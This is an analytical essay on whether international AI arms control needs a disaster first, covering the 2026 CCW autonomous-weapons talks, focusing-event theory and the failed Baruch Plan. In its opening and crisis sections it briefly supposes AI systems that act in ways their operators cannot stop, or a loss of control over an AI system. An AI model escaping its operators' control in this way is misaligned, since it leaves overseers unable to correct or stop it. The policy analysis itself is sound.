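# Does AI arms control need a catastrophe first? The missing disaster as an explanation for slow international rules

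## The claim that AI arms control is waiting for a disaster

AI arms control means international rules that limit what states or companies may build or do with military AI or with highly capable AI. The term covers weapons that use AI now, such as drones that pick their own targets, as well as general-purpose systems, which might in future help someone make a pathogen or might act in ways that the company running them cannot stop. A red line is an AI behaviour or use that an agreement would forbid outright. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, wants red lines against autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control, with restrictions on the rest, as Anews reported in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

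By December 2026, no binding agreement limited either sort of AI in the way that treaties limit nuclear tests or ozone-depleting chemicals. A binding agreement creates obligations under international law, unlike a declaration or a voluntary pledge. A common explanation is that no disaster has yet forced governments to act. This may be partly right, but it treats several different claims as one, and governments have done more without a disaster than it suggests, though far less than campaigners asked for.

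### What existed by December 2026

The campaigners made their most general demand in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open appeal from September 2025. Its signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI and a way to enforce them. No such agreement appeared close at the start of December.

The closest thing to a negotiation was on autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its rules on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols. Most governments want to add one on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the convention's group of governmental experts on the subject, the GGE on LAWS, provisionally describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological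 components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This excludes a remotely piloted drone if a human decides on every strike, but a weapon can meet the description without using AI.

The ordinary laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so the dispute is over whether these weapons need rules of their own. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that they do, in large part because whoever uses one probably will not know who or what it will hit.

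From 2024 to 2026, the experts worked under a deliberately narrow mandate. They were to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning without settling whether it would be binding, according to the mandate as quoted by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. They adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for negotiations on rules. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News in *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

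The decision then fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the draft through the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his account is not neutral, but it is very detailed. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". The old mandate used the same wording, so choosing it would have effectively left the mandate unchanged. On Friday the term "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed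 able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By half past three the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

States finally agreed to give the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions seem fair. Moving from listing elements to drafting an instrument is a real step, but nothing obliges states to make the instrument binding, and Russia and the United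 States will each have the same veto in 2028 that they had in 2026.

Accounts differ on how to divide the blame. Løvold blames Washington along with Moscow. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, in *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, relays a Guardian report in which diplomats accuse Russia of bad faith but say the American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept. The same report describes China and Iran as open to a new protocol. It also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding deal, which seems inconsistent with its statement that European and NATO states supported a protocol or were willing to consider one.

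The October vote matters more than the drafting in judging whether AI arms control is waiting for a disaster. Some 163 states asked for negotiations without waiting for a catastrophe, though support is easy for a country with no such weapons to give up. The claim that "governments need a shock" is therefore too broad. If a disaster is needed, it is needed to persuade a few governments, most of which build these weapons or hope to, in a forum where one refusal can block agreement.

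It is also unclear whether the harm is missing. *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (Africanews, 2026) mentions alarm over the use of lethal autonomous weapons in Sudan, Ukraine and the Middle East, though activists say the weapons have yet to be widely deployed. The talks may instead lack a disaster that people can recognise as one. Anews points out that public information does not always establish how far a human took part in a given attack. When the harm is spread across many strikes during a war and the human role is in doubt, diplomats have few clear examples to cite.

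There is one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty is not arms control, because it excludes national defence, parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it sets no limit on what anyone may build. Its nearest provision to a prohibition requires each party to assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

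The UN, for its part, has a scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments and others meet to talk. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. Neither can make rules and both leave military AI aside. Even talking turns out to be contentious: on 25 November 2026 another General Assembly committee approved a draft on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, according to EconoTimes, in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). That is a much narrower margin than the weapons resolution got, on what looks like a milder text. (The United States and China have also made arrangements of their own, which come up later with the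 attack on Hugging Face.)

### Who expects a crisis to break the deadlock, and who refuses to wait

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the London policy institute Chatham House, sets out this explanation at length. It starts with the obstacles. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to accept limits by treaty. China cannot accept verification (checks that each party is complying) if it gives outsiders access to training processes and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Middle powers are betting on AI for growth and worry about losing access to it. Private investment far exceeds anything states can raise. On this view, better-designed summits will not remove any of these obstacles.

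A crisis might bring about AI arms control. It could be a financial collapse, the misuse of autonomous weapons or the loss of control over an AI system. Wilkinson and colleagues expect such an event to shorten the time for decisions, weaken vetoes and make inaction more damaging than coordination.

They hedge the claim, writing that rapid progress "may only become possible" once the costs of inaction grow too great, and that international regimes have "rarely" come from foresight alone. They do not think crises are desirable. They concede that past crises have not reliably produced good governance, only governance of some kind, and that much depends on what institutions have prepared beforehand.

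The choice of cases is a weakness for anyone who wants to know whether a disaster is needed. Wilkinson and colleagues cite Chernobyl and study the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, all of which begin with a shock. Such cases can show what tends to follow a shock and how the response goes wrong, but to find out whether states fail to agree without one, we have to look at technologies they limited, or tried to limit, before anything terrible had happened.

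Many people who worry about the worst risks from AI hold a blunter version of this claim. They assume that governments will do nothing until there is a warning shot, an event short of the worst outcome that makes a larger danger believable, and some say they hope for one.

In the TIME opinion piece *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The word "another" implies that at least one warning has already come. Middle East Monitor's *Don’t wait for the blackout* (2026) made a similar appeal for binding rules in November. These claims about what governments ought to do could be right even if governments will not act until a disaster happens.

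Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, come closer to disputing the fact. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons. They point out that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. These examples count against the need for a disaster only if the rules came before the disaster, which is open to doubt in both fields.

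Another objection is that people compare AI with the wrong things. Politicians could mostly wait safely for a disaster like Chernobyl, since it was unlikely to kill them personally. A single AI incident could kill everyone, and nothing guarantees that a smaller one would happen first. Leaders who understood this would treat AI as they treat a possible war with a rival power. On this view, the problem is more inattention than indifference, and job losses, a public statement by scientists or an incident that does little damage could get leaders' attention without a catastrophe.

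Defenders of this view cite nuclear weapons, whose power governments grasped before anyone had set one off. But the example seems to count against them, because those governments responded by building the bomb. A government can take a danger seriously without accepting limits on it, and a leader who thinks that AI could decide a war has a reason to want it first. Critics also doubt that people come to fear such things by reasoning. They say these beliefs are emotional and change when something visceral happens, although a vivid enough scenario or film might have the same effect as real deaths.

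### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

The claim that AI arms control is waiting for a disaster can mean that a disaster is necessary for a treaty, that one would be sufficient, or only that one would make a treaty come sooner or turn out stronger. Different facts would count against each reading.

In its strict form, the claim is that states never accept binding limits on a technology until it has done great harm. One clear counterexample would refute this, and the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers may be one. A later section examines it along with other early bans. But few careful people hold the strict form. Wilkinson and colleagues say "rarely", and challenging that would take several counterexamples involving technologies that, like AI, powerful states badly wanted, because a ban on a weapon that nobody much cared for is weak evidence.

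If a disaster is sufficient to produce a treaty, a treaty should follow every disaster that is large enough. A great disaster followed by no agreement, or by talks that collapsed, would count against this claim. Defenders can always reply that the disaster was too small, so the claim can be tested only if they say in advance how large it must be, and of what kind. Wilkinson and colleagues do not claim that a disaster is sufficient, since their case for preparation assumes that a crisis can pass without producing an agreement.

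The claim that a disaster merely helps is the most plausible of these claims and also the hardest to test, because nobody can rerun history without the disaster. The claim would be weaker if negotiators were already on course to agree on the same text at the same date, or if the disaster made rival powers trust each other less and the rules arrived later or weaker. The best evidence is probably whether the states that had been refusing to agree changed position after the disaster and gave it as their reason, though that reason may be a pretext.

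People move from one of these claims to another without noticing. Someone who blames the present lack of a treaty on the lack of a disaster must think that a disaster is necessary, or at least a great help. Predicting that the next disaster will bring a treaty requires the much stronger claim that a disaster is close to sufficient, and the delay so far doesn't support that.

Great-power rivalry, the difficulty of verification, the money at stake and disagreement among scientists about the size of the danger could each produce the same delay whether or not a disaster had happened. In Wilkinson and colleagues' account, obstacles like these cause the deadlock, and a crisis might break it. The missing disaster therefore explains the delay only to the extent that a disaster would remove or outweigh those obstacles. Løvold reports hallway talk in Geneva that the head of the Russian delegation insisted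 Moscow had sent no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The AI record alone cannot show whether a massacre by autonomous drones would have changed Moscow's position, so older cases in which a disaster did happen are a better place to look.

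## How a shock is supposed to lead to a treaty

People who say that a disaster would lead to AI arms control can appeal to well-known theories, but these are mostly about US domestic policy. In these theories, a disaster draws attention to a problem, organised groups use the attention to push a proposal they already had, and officials adopt it if the politics allow. Any of these steps can fail, and more can go wrong when the result has to be a treaty.

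### From the event to the decision

The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known version in a 1984 book based on interviews with people who worked on health care and transport policy. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of this research for the Brookings Institution, describes the three largely independent "streams" in Kingdon's theory. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem that government should deal with. In the policy stream, experts and officials work up proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in public mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, so that a decision becomes possible. Somebody still has to use the window, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs because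 they invest effort in joining a prepared solution to a problem when a window opens.

Kingdon thought that a worsening indicator, such as the unemployment or crime rate, could open a window without a disaster. He also thought that a disaster needs what he called an accompaniment, meaning ideas already in circulation, to change policy. So on his theory a disaster may help a lot, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change of policy.

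Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely to cover disasters, but also a policymaker's personal experience or a symbol that catches on, such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, narrowed the term in a 1997 book so that he could study such events systematically. Under his definition, quoted by Alexandrova (2015) in *Upsetting the agenda*, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or suggests that harm could follow, and the harm is or could be concentrated in one place or community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

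Because the definition counts suggested harm, it can include near misses, which came close to disaster but did little or none of the feared harm. It fits slow disasters less well, such as pandemics, which build up over weeks and months. However, *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes COVID-19 as a prime example of a focusing event.

Concentration matters because many deaths at once get more attention than the same number spread out. Kingdon used this to explain why plane crashes affect policy more than car accidents do, even though flying is safer. Harm from autonomous weapons likewise gets less attention if it is spread over many strikes. Several events close together can partly make up for this, because people who dismiss one accident as a fluke may see two as a trend.

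In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, recording how large each event was, for instance in deaths or property damage, and how much the agenda grew afterwards. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) reported that most such events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field, but that what organised groups did next varied with the type of event and with who was already active there. The oil spills and nuclear accidents are closer parallels to AI because people cause them, so governments can try to prevent them, whereas governments can do little about an earthquake or a hurricane except limit the damage.

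The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 largely fits the theory. Television showed oiled birds and sea mammals off Alaska, in what viewers thought of as pristine wilderness. Environmental groups then testified in Congress more often and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil industry representatives testified less often and preferred to discuss oil spills in general. Congress had failed for fourteen years to pass legislation on cleaning up oil spills, although a proposal had been under debate since long before the Exxon Valdez ran aground. Birkland credits public outrage over the visible damage with ending the deadlock, which allowed the proposal to pass.

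The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. It did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody, so the nuclear industry was willing to discuss it in Congress, where its representatives argued that the back-up safety systems had worked. Opinion on nuclear power had also split into hostile camps well before the accident, so fewer people were open to changing their minds.

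Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why a policy can stay the same for decades and then change a great deal in a short time. Cairney (2011) explains their answer in *Punctuated Equilibrium*. In what they call a policy monopoly, a small circle of officials and interest groups controls an issue by presenting it as technical, dull or already solved, so that few outsiders take an interest. Excluded groups try to break the monopoly by taking the issue to others, such as a court, another legislative committee or the public. If they get enough people to see the issue differently, the circle loses control and policy can change quickly.

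A disaster can help with this, but Cairney warns against treating each burst of change as the work of a single event. Baumgartner and Jones found, for example, that the closed circle running American nuclear policy had broken up by 1974, and that the civilian nuclear option was by then dead "for all practical purposes". The Three Mile Island accident, which many people believe caused the industry's collapse, came five years later. Someone who looked only at the accident and its aftermath would credit it with a change that was already well under way.

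### Why attention often leads to little

In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland calls his original theory "rather mechanistic". He had assumed that an event makes the causes of a problem clearer, so that policymakers learn what went wrong and fix it. He now thinks that extra attention does not necessarily make anything clearer, and that an event may produce no change at all. In the abstract of *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*, he also admits that his first models considered the features of the event but not the state of the policy and politics streams, meaning whether anyone had a solution ready and whether the politics favoured it. That is a big omission if we want to predict a treaty from the size of a disaster.

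One of his examples is the attacks of 11 September 2001. The hijackers got weapons past airport security and entered cockpits whose doors did not lock. The obvious repairs were to screening and cockpit doors, and Congress did act on both. But the most immediate result was the Patriot Act, which made terrorism-related crimes easier to prosecute. The political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. The official commission on the attacks began work more than a year afterwards and reported in 2004, well after Congress had passed the Patriot Act and created the Department of Homeland Security. Even in aviation, people used the attacks to revive many older ideas, including better bomb detectors, that had little to do with how these hijackers got on board.

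After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, Americans blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded schools, among other things. Congress approved harsher penalties and money for school security because it had the power and the votes to pass them. After an AI disaster, governments might similarly adopt whichever text was ready and acceptable, whether or not it dealt with what had gone wrong.

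Opponents of a new rule can often wait until the pressure to "do something" eases, so its supporters have to act quickly. Birkland expects the number of proposed solutions to jump straight after an event and then shrink as people notice the costs and drop the unrealistic ideas. He also suggests that an event could make a problem too clear. Some vagueness leaves room for compromise, and without it the defenders of existing policy may resist change more strongly. American mass shootings may be an example. They may also show that frequent events stop getting the attention that rare ones do.

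Signé explains that later researchers have divided Kingdon's window in two. In an agenda window, a problem is linked to a possible solution and a government takes up the issue. In a decision window, supporters have to get the proposal adopted, which may mean bargaining with whoever can veto it. A shock can open an agenda window without removing any vetoes. Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons for years, so the issue is already on the agenda. A disaster that only brought more attention would not give campaigners the consent they need from the states that keep refusing.

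### When many governments have to agree

Each government has its own elections, lobbies and crises, so a policy window may open in one country when it has closed in another or never opened there. Consensus rules make this worse because a disaster has to change the position of even the most reluctant state, while in a national legislature it usually has to shift only enough votes for a majority.

The University of Sydney's *Too many cooks spoil the treaty* (2026) contrasts two environmental negotiations under UN rules of this kind. States agreed on protecting the high seas, but their talks on plastic pollution collapsed again in August 2025. The article attributes such failures to governments that see ambitious rules as contrary to their short-term political and economic interests. The plastics talks failed even though the threat from plastic pollution is well known.

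Campaigners can look for another venue, much as Baumgartner and Jones describe. If one state blocks a text in the CCW, the others can take the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, or negotiate a treaty among themselves. But neither route binds the states that refuse. When a few powerful countries dominate a technology, a treaty without them may leave most of the problem unaddressed.

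After states agree on a text, an arms control treaty normally requires ratification, in which each state obtains whatever approval its own law demands and then formally accepts the obligations. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must consent. Ratification can take years. By then, attention to the disaster will have faded, probably faster in countries it did not affect, and the government that signed in alarm may have left office. A shock therefore has to motivate governments both at signing and at ratification, or else motivate them so strongly at the start that they still feel committed later.

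Researchers have rarely tested how leaders respond to large numbers of events abroad. Alexandrova did so for the European Council, where the leaders of the European Union's member states meet. She used databases of disasters, wars and terrorist attacks to identify 4,725 potential focusing events outside the EU between 1975 and 2012. The leaders mentioned 97 of them, or about 2 per cent, in the written conclusions of their meetings.

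The leaders were more likely to mention an event if more people died in it. They mentioned about 7 per cent of wars and terrorist attacks, against roughly 0.5 per cent of disasters. (The coefficient in the article's table implies that the odds were about ten times as high for man-made events. The text puts them only 0.10 per cent higher, which looks like a slip.) Violence near the EU's borders was more likely to be mentioned than violence elsewhere. Events also competed for attention, so each was less likely to be mentioned if it happened in a year with many others or in a country with a long run of crises. The Haiti earthquake of January 2010 killed over 200,000 people, yet the leaders did not discuss it at their next summit, which was about Greek debt.

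Once the leaders had decided to mention an event, the death toll no longer made a clear difference to how much space they gave it. The space depended on whether the country was a neighbour and, to a small extent, on how much it traded with the EU. This is discouraging for anyone who expects the size of a disaster to move governments. If autonomous drones killed thousands of people in Sudan, the governments with the power to block a treaty might express concern and then continue as before.

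The study is a limited guide to AI. Alexandrova's man-made events all seem to be wars and terrorist attacks, because industrial accidents came from the same database as earthquakes and floods. We therefore cannot infer that leaders would pay more attention to an accident with a machine than to a flood. She also counted text in official conclusions, which need not lead to a decision, let alone a treaty. The European Council's members are close allies who meet several times a year, and Russia, China and the United States would presumably find it harder to react together.

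Governments might not even agree on what had happened. Birkland notes that after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the United States and several European countries debated nuclear power again and reached different conclusions. Weapons could make such disagreements worse, because a government may take another country's disaster as proof that the weapon works. A country harmed by a rival's system might also want a better system of its own more than a rule for everyone.

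Some researchers have adapted Kingdon's theory to international talks. Suara (2015), in *Understanding Policy Change*, treats the UN climate conferences as policy windows. These conferences follow a timetable, as the CCW's meetings do, so negotiators get some chances to act even without a disaster. The timetable can also hurt them if a disaster strikes long before the next decision is due. Rietig (2021), in *Multilevel reinforcing dynamics*, modifies the theory to account for how national, regional and international policy-making affect each other. A shock might then lead to a treaty indirectly, by changing the law in one large country whose diplomats later press for the same rule abroad.

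Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) ask whether the theory's flexibility is a drawback, because researchers may struggle to define its streams and windows precisely enough to identify them. The worry applies with some force to treaties, because a historian looking back from any successful agreement can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and some favourable politics, and call their meeting a window.

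### Five questions to ask of every case

One protection against this is to ask the same questions about every case, including those in which no treaty followed.

1. Did the shock come before the negotiations and the draft text? If diplomats had already written most of the treaty, the shock may have hurried them or changed some provisions, but it cannot explain why they started. There may also have been earlier shocks, so it helps to look at how the talks began as well as how they ended.

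2. Which government changed its position, and do records tie the change to the shock? Instructions to negotiators and minutes from the time are better evidence than memoirs, since politicians may like to say later that a tragedy moved them. A new leader, a cheaper substitute or a better means of verification could have produced the same change.

3. Were a forum and a draft ready? The Exxon Valdez spill struck when Congress had already spent years on the legislation. If successful cases nearly always had a forum and a draft, and failed ones did not, then preparation may deserve much of the credit that people give to disasters.

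4. Did the harm or fear fall on the states whose consent was needed, and did they agree on its cause? Fear belongs in the question because a near miss may frighten leaders who have suffered no damage. Agreement on the cause matters because states that blame different things will want different rules, and a state that blames its rival may want no common rule at all.

5. How long did the rule take, and how much narrower was it than what its supporters had asked for? A treaty may come quickly because negotiators dropped the hard parts. The time to signature and the time until the treaty took effect can also tell different stories, especially if an important state signed and never ratified.

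The answers have different implications for whether a disaster is necessary, sufficient or merely helpful, so adding them up into a score would be a mistake.

### Crises that people remember because a treaty followed

People remember some crises partly because a treaty followed, so a list made from memory will tend to overstate how often crises lead to treaties. Researchers call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome they are meant to explain. Birkland concedes that his own field may do something similar, since scholars tend to study policy areas prone to disasters.

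Suppose that eight out of ten arms control treaties came soon after a crisis. How strongly this suggests that crises produce treaties depends on how many crises there were. If there were only ten, and each of the eight treaties followed a different one, then most crises were followed by a treaty. If there were four hundred, only one in fifty was, and crises were so common that almost any treaty would have come soon after one by chance.

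Alexandrova's numbers suggest that the second situation is closer to normal. The European leaders left out nearly fifty events for every one they mentioned, and getting into a summit's conclusions is far easier than producing a treaty. Death tolls helped to decide which events the leaders mentioned at all, but made no clear difference to how much space the 97 mentioned events received. Someone who examined only those 97 might also conclude that death tolls hardly matter.

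The word "potential" in Birkland's definition deals with part of the problem. He says that nobody can know how much an event focused attention until they have observed its effects, and he usually looked at the two years that followed. Judging events by their effects is reasonable in research, but it is circular as a defense of a prediction. If an event counts as a real shock only when a treaty follows, the claim that real shocks lead to treaties is true by definition. Anyone making that claim therefore has to define a shock by the event's size, place and kind.

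A treaty that stopped a weapon before anyone used it is also easier to forget than one that followed a massacre, because there are no ruins or anniversaries to remind people of it. This makes disasters look more necessary than they are. A fair comparison would cover disasters with and without treaties, treaties without disasters, and technologies that had neither. The last group is hard to list because so many of those technologies never became an issue. Near misses are even harder to list because governments have reasons to keep the military ones secret. We cannot work out from a handful of famous cases how often a disaster leads to a treaty, but we can check whether the supposed chain of events ever happened and, where it did not, which step failed.

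## Hiroshima and the failure of the Baruch Plan

The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 are the hardest case for the view that a large enough disaster is sufficient for arms control. No one can argue that they were too small. The United Nations had a commission on atomic energy within six months, and the US State Department had a detailed plan within eight. But governments agreed on no limits, and four years after the bombings a second country had the bomb.

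The exact death toll is unknown, partly because the bombs destroyed the cities' records. Germany's radiation protection office, the BfS, estimates 90,000 to 166,000 acute deaths among Hiroshima's 340,000 to 350,000 inhabitants, and 60,000 to 80,000 among Nagasaki's 250,000 to 270,000. The combined toll is at least 150,000 people and perhaps nearly 250,000.

The bombings meet most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but the United States carried them out deliberately, and it was also the country with the most to give up in any agreement.

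### From the bombings to a vote

The idea of controlling the bomb internationally is older than the bombings. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and start negotiating before an arms race began. He achieved little. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Roosevelt came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk, and Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Within months of Hiroshima, international control became official American policy. The end of secrecy must partly explain the change, since hardly anyone had known there was a bomb to control. Hiroshima both revealed the weapon and killed tens of thousands of people, so we cannot tell whether a public test in a desert would have had a similar effect.

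On 15 November 1945, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, proposed a UN commission. Their declaration (Truman Library, 1945) asked the commission to propose ways to exchange basic science, confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminate atomic weapons from national armaments, and protect states that complied from those that cheated. The three leaders would not share practical know-how until enforceable safeguards existed. Stalin accepted the commission in December, and the General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946 with the same four tasks.

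The declaration also admitted a difficulty that affected every later plan. Military and industrial uses of atomic energy depend largely on the same methods and processes (Carnegie Endowment, 2005), so a country with a civilian atomic industry would have much of what it needed for a bomb.

A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal tried to deal with this. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, did most of the drafting. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 started from the view that inspection alone would not work, partly because, as The Spectator (1946) put it, inspectors "would not always know what to look for". It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's supply of atomic raw materials and carry out all "dangerous" activities, meaning those with military applications. Countries could still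 run power stations on fuel that the authority supplied. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single country would have them all if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its facilities in phases and its bombs last, but the report gave no date for it to stop making bombs.

The plan relied heavily on an unproven technique. Oppenheimer hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, a different form of the same element, to make the fuel hard to turn into a bomb. Other scientists criticised the idea soon after the plan became public, and the technique has not worked as he hoped.

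Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch offered the commission a tougher version. The authority would still own or manage the most dangerous activities, but private companies would do the mining and refining. A survey of Soviet raw materials would come first. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to use their veto to escape it.

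Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal. A treaty would ban atomic weapons, and states would destroy their existing ones within three months of its taking effect. Atomic industry would stay in national hands, and each state would punish violators under its own law. Two committees would arrange scientific exchange and oversee compliance under the Security Council, where the veto would remain.

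At the end of December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, which seems to be a mistake.) The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union had a veto there, so it went no further, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Talks continued without result, and by mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegate to withdraw.

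### Who would have to give up the bomb first

The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted a world without atomic weapons. They disagreed about the order of the steps toward it, which mattered because only the United States had the bomb.

*Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, which Evatt sent to the Australian prime minister, includes Baruch's conditions. The United States could keep making bombs until states had agreed on an adequate system of control, with punishments, and put it into operation. It would then stop, dispose of the bombs it had and give the authority its know-how.

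Under the plan, foreigners would first have surveyed the Soviet Union's uranium. The Soviet Union would then have had to open its atomic facilities and transfer the dangerous ones to the authority, giving up its own route to a bomb. American factories could have kept producing bombs throughout. If the process had broken down halfway, the United States would have had an arsenal and a good idea of where the Soviet facilities were, while the Soviet Union would have had neither a bomb nor a secret programme. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, so Moscow had some reason to worry that the inspectors' maps would reach the American military.

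Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected at the time that Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, before Washington decided whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could leave early and lose little.

Gromyko's sequence would have put the Americans at risk instead. They would have had to destroy their bombs within three months and then rely on Soviet law to punish any Soviet official who built one. The US Army was demobilising quickly while Soviet troops remained in Europe. Washington therefore refused to give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history.

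A fairer sequence would have required each side to give up something of similar value at each stage, but it is hard to see what the Soviet Union could have offered at the start that matched a working bomb. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also probably have looked to Stalin like a threat to his security.

The veto got more attention than it deserved. Acheson and Wallace both pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond with force whether or not the Security Council approved. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called Baruch's no-veto clause "unrealistic". But the clause was difficult to drop because Baruch had told the American public that it was essential. Papers Past's *United States' Stand* reported that in October he said the United States would sign no agreement that included a veto. The veto was useful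 to Moscow because Washington's allies dominated the UN. The ten votes for Baruch's proposals suggest that an authority that decided by majority might have overruled Soviet objections.

### Whether any plan could have worked

Some historians think Stalin would have refused any plan. Holloway's evidence in the Wilson Center article includes the crash programme to build a bomb that Stalin launched in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused it. Gromyko said about forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

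That is strong evidence, but Gromyko's remark is a recollection, and a government can build a weapon and still be willing to trade it away. The Soviet position also moved a little. On 7 November 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to approve a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later, although Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* states that neither side "budged an inch" in the six months after Baruch's speech. Molotov's reason was that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for its silence on control, so the proposal looks more like an answer to criticism than a change in Soviet aims. Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable.

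Other historians put more of the blame on Washington. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock for the view that Baruch's plan was an "obvious propaganda ploy". Baruch's changes also have less sinister explanations. He disliked being a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he may have wanted to protect private industry or limit the damage to the United States if the Soviet Union cheated. But historians largely agree that he and his advisers preferred no deal to a weaker one, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. By the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet Union got much the same offer whether Baruch meant the plan to fail or merely didn't mind if it did.

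This confidence rested on bad information. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. The American lead was also smaller than many officials believed. One war plan from January 1946 called for 196 bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were.

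Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that there were several obstacles and removing one would not have been enough. They doubt that clearer policymaking would have saved the talks. Success would have needed a much bigger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 and a more accommodating successor, equal military strength on both sides, or leaders who cared far more about a distant arms race. They warn that this is a single case and that there is little research on the Soviet side. Still, their explanation seems right, because neither Stalin nor Baruch showed much willingness to make concessions for an agreement.

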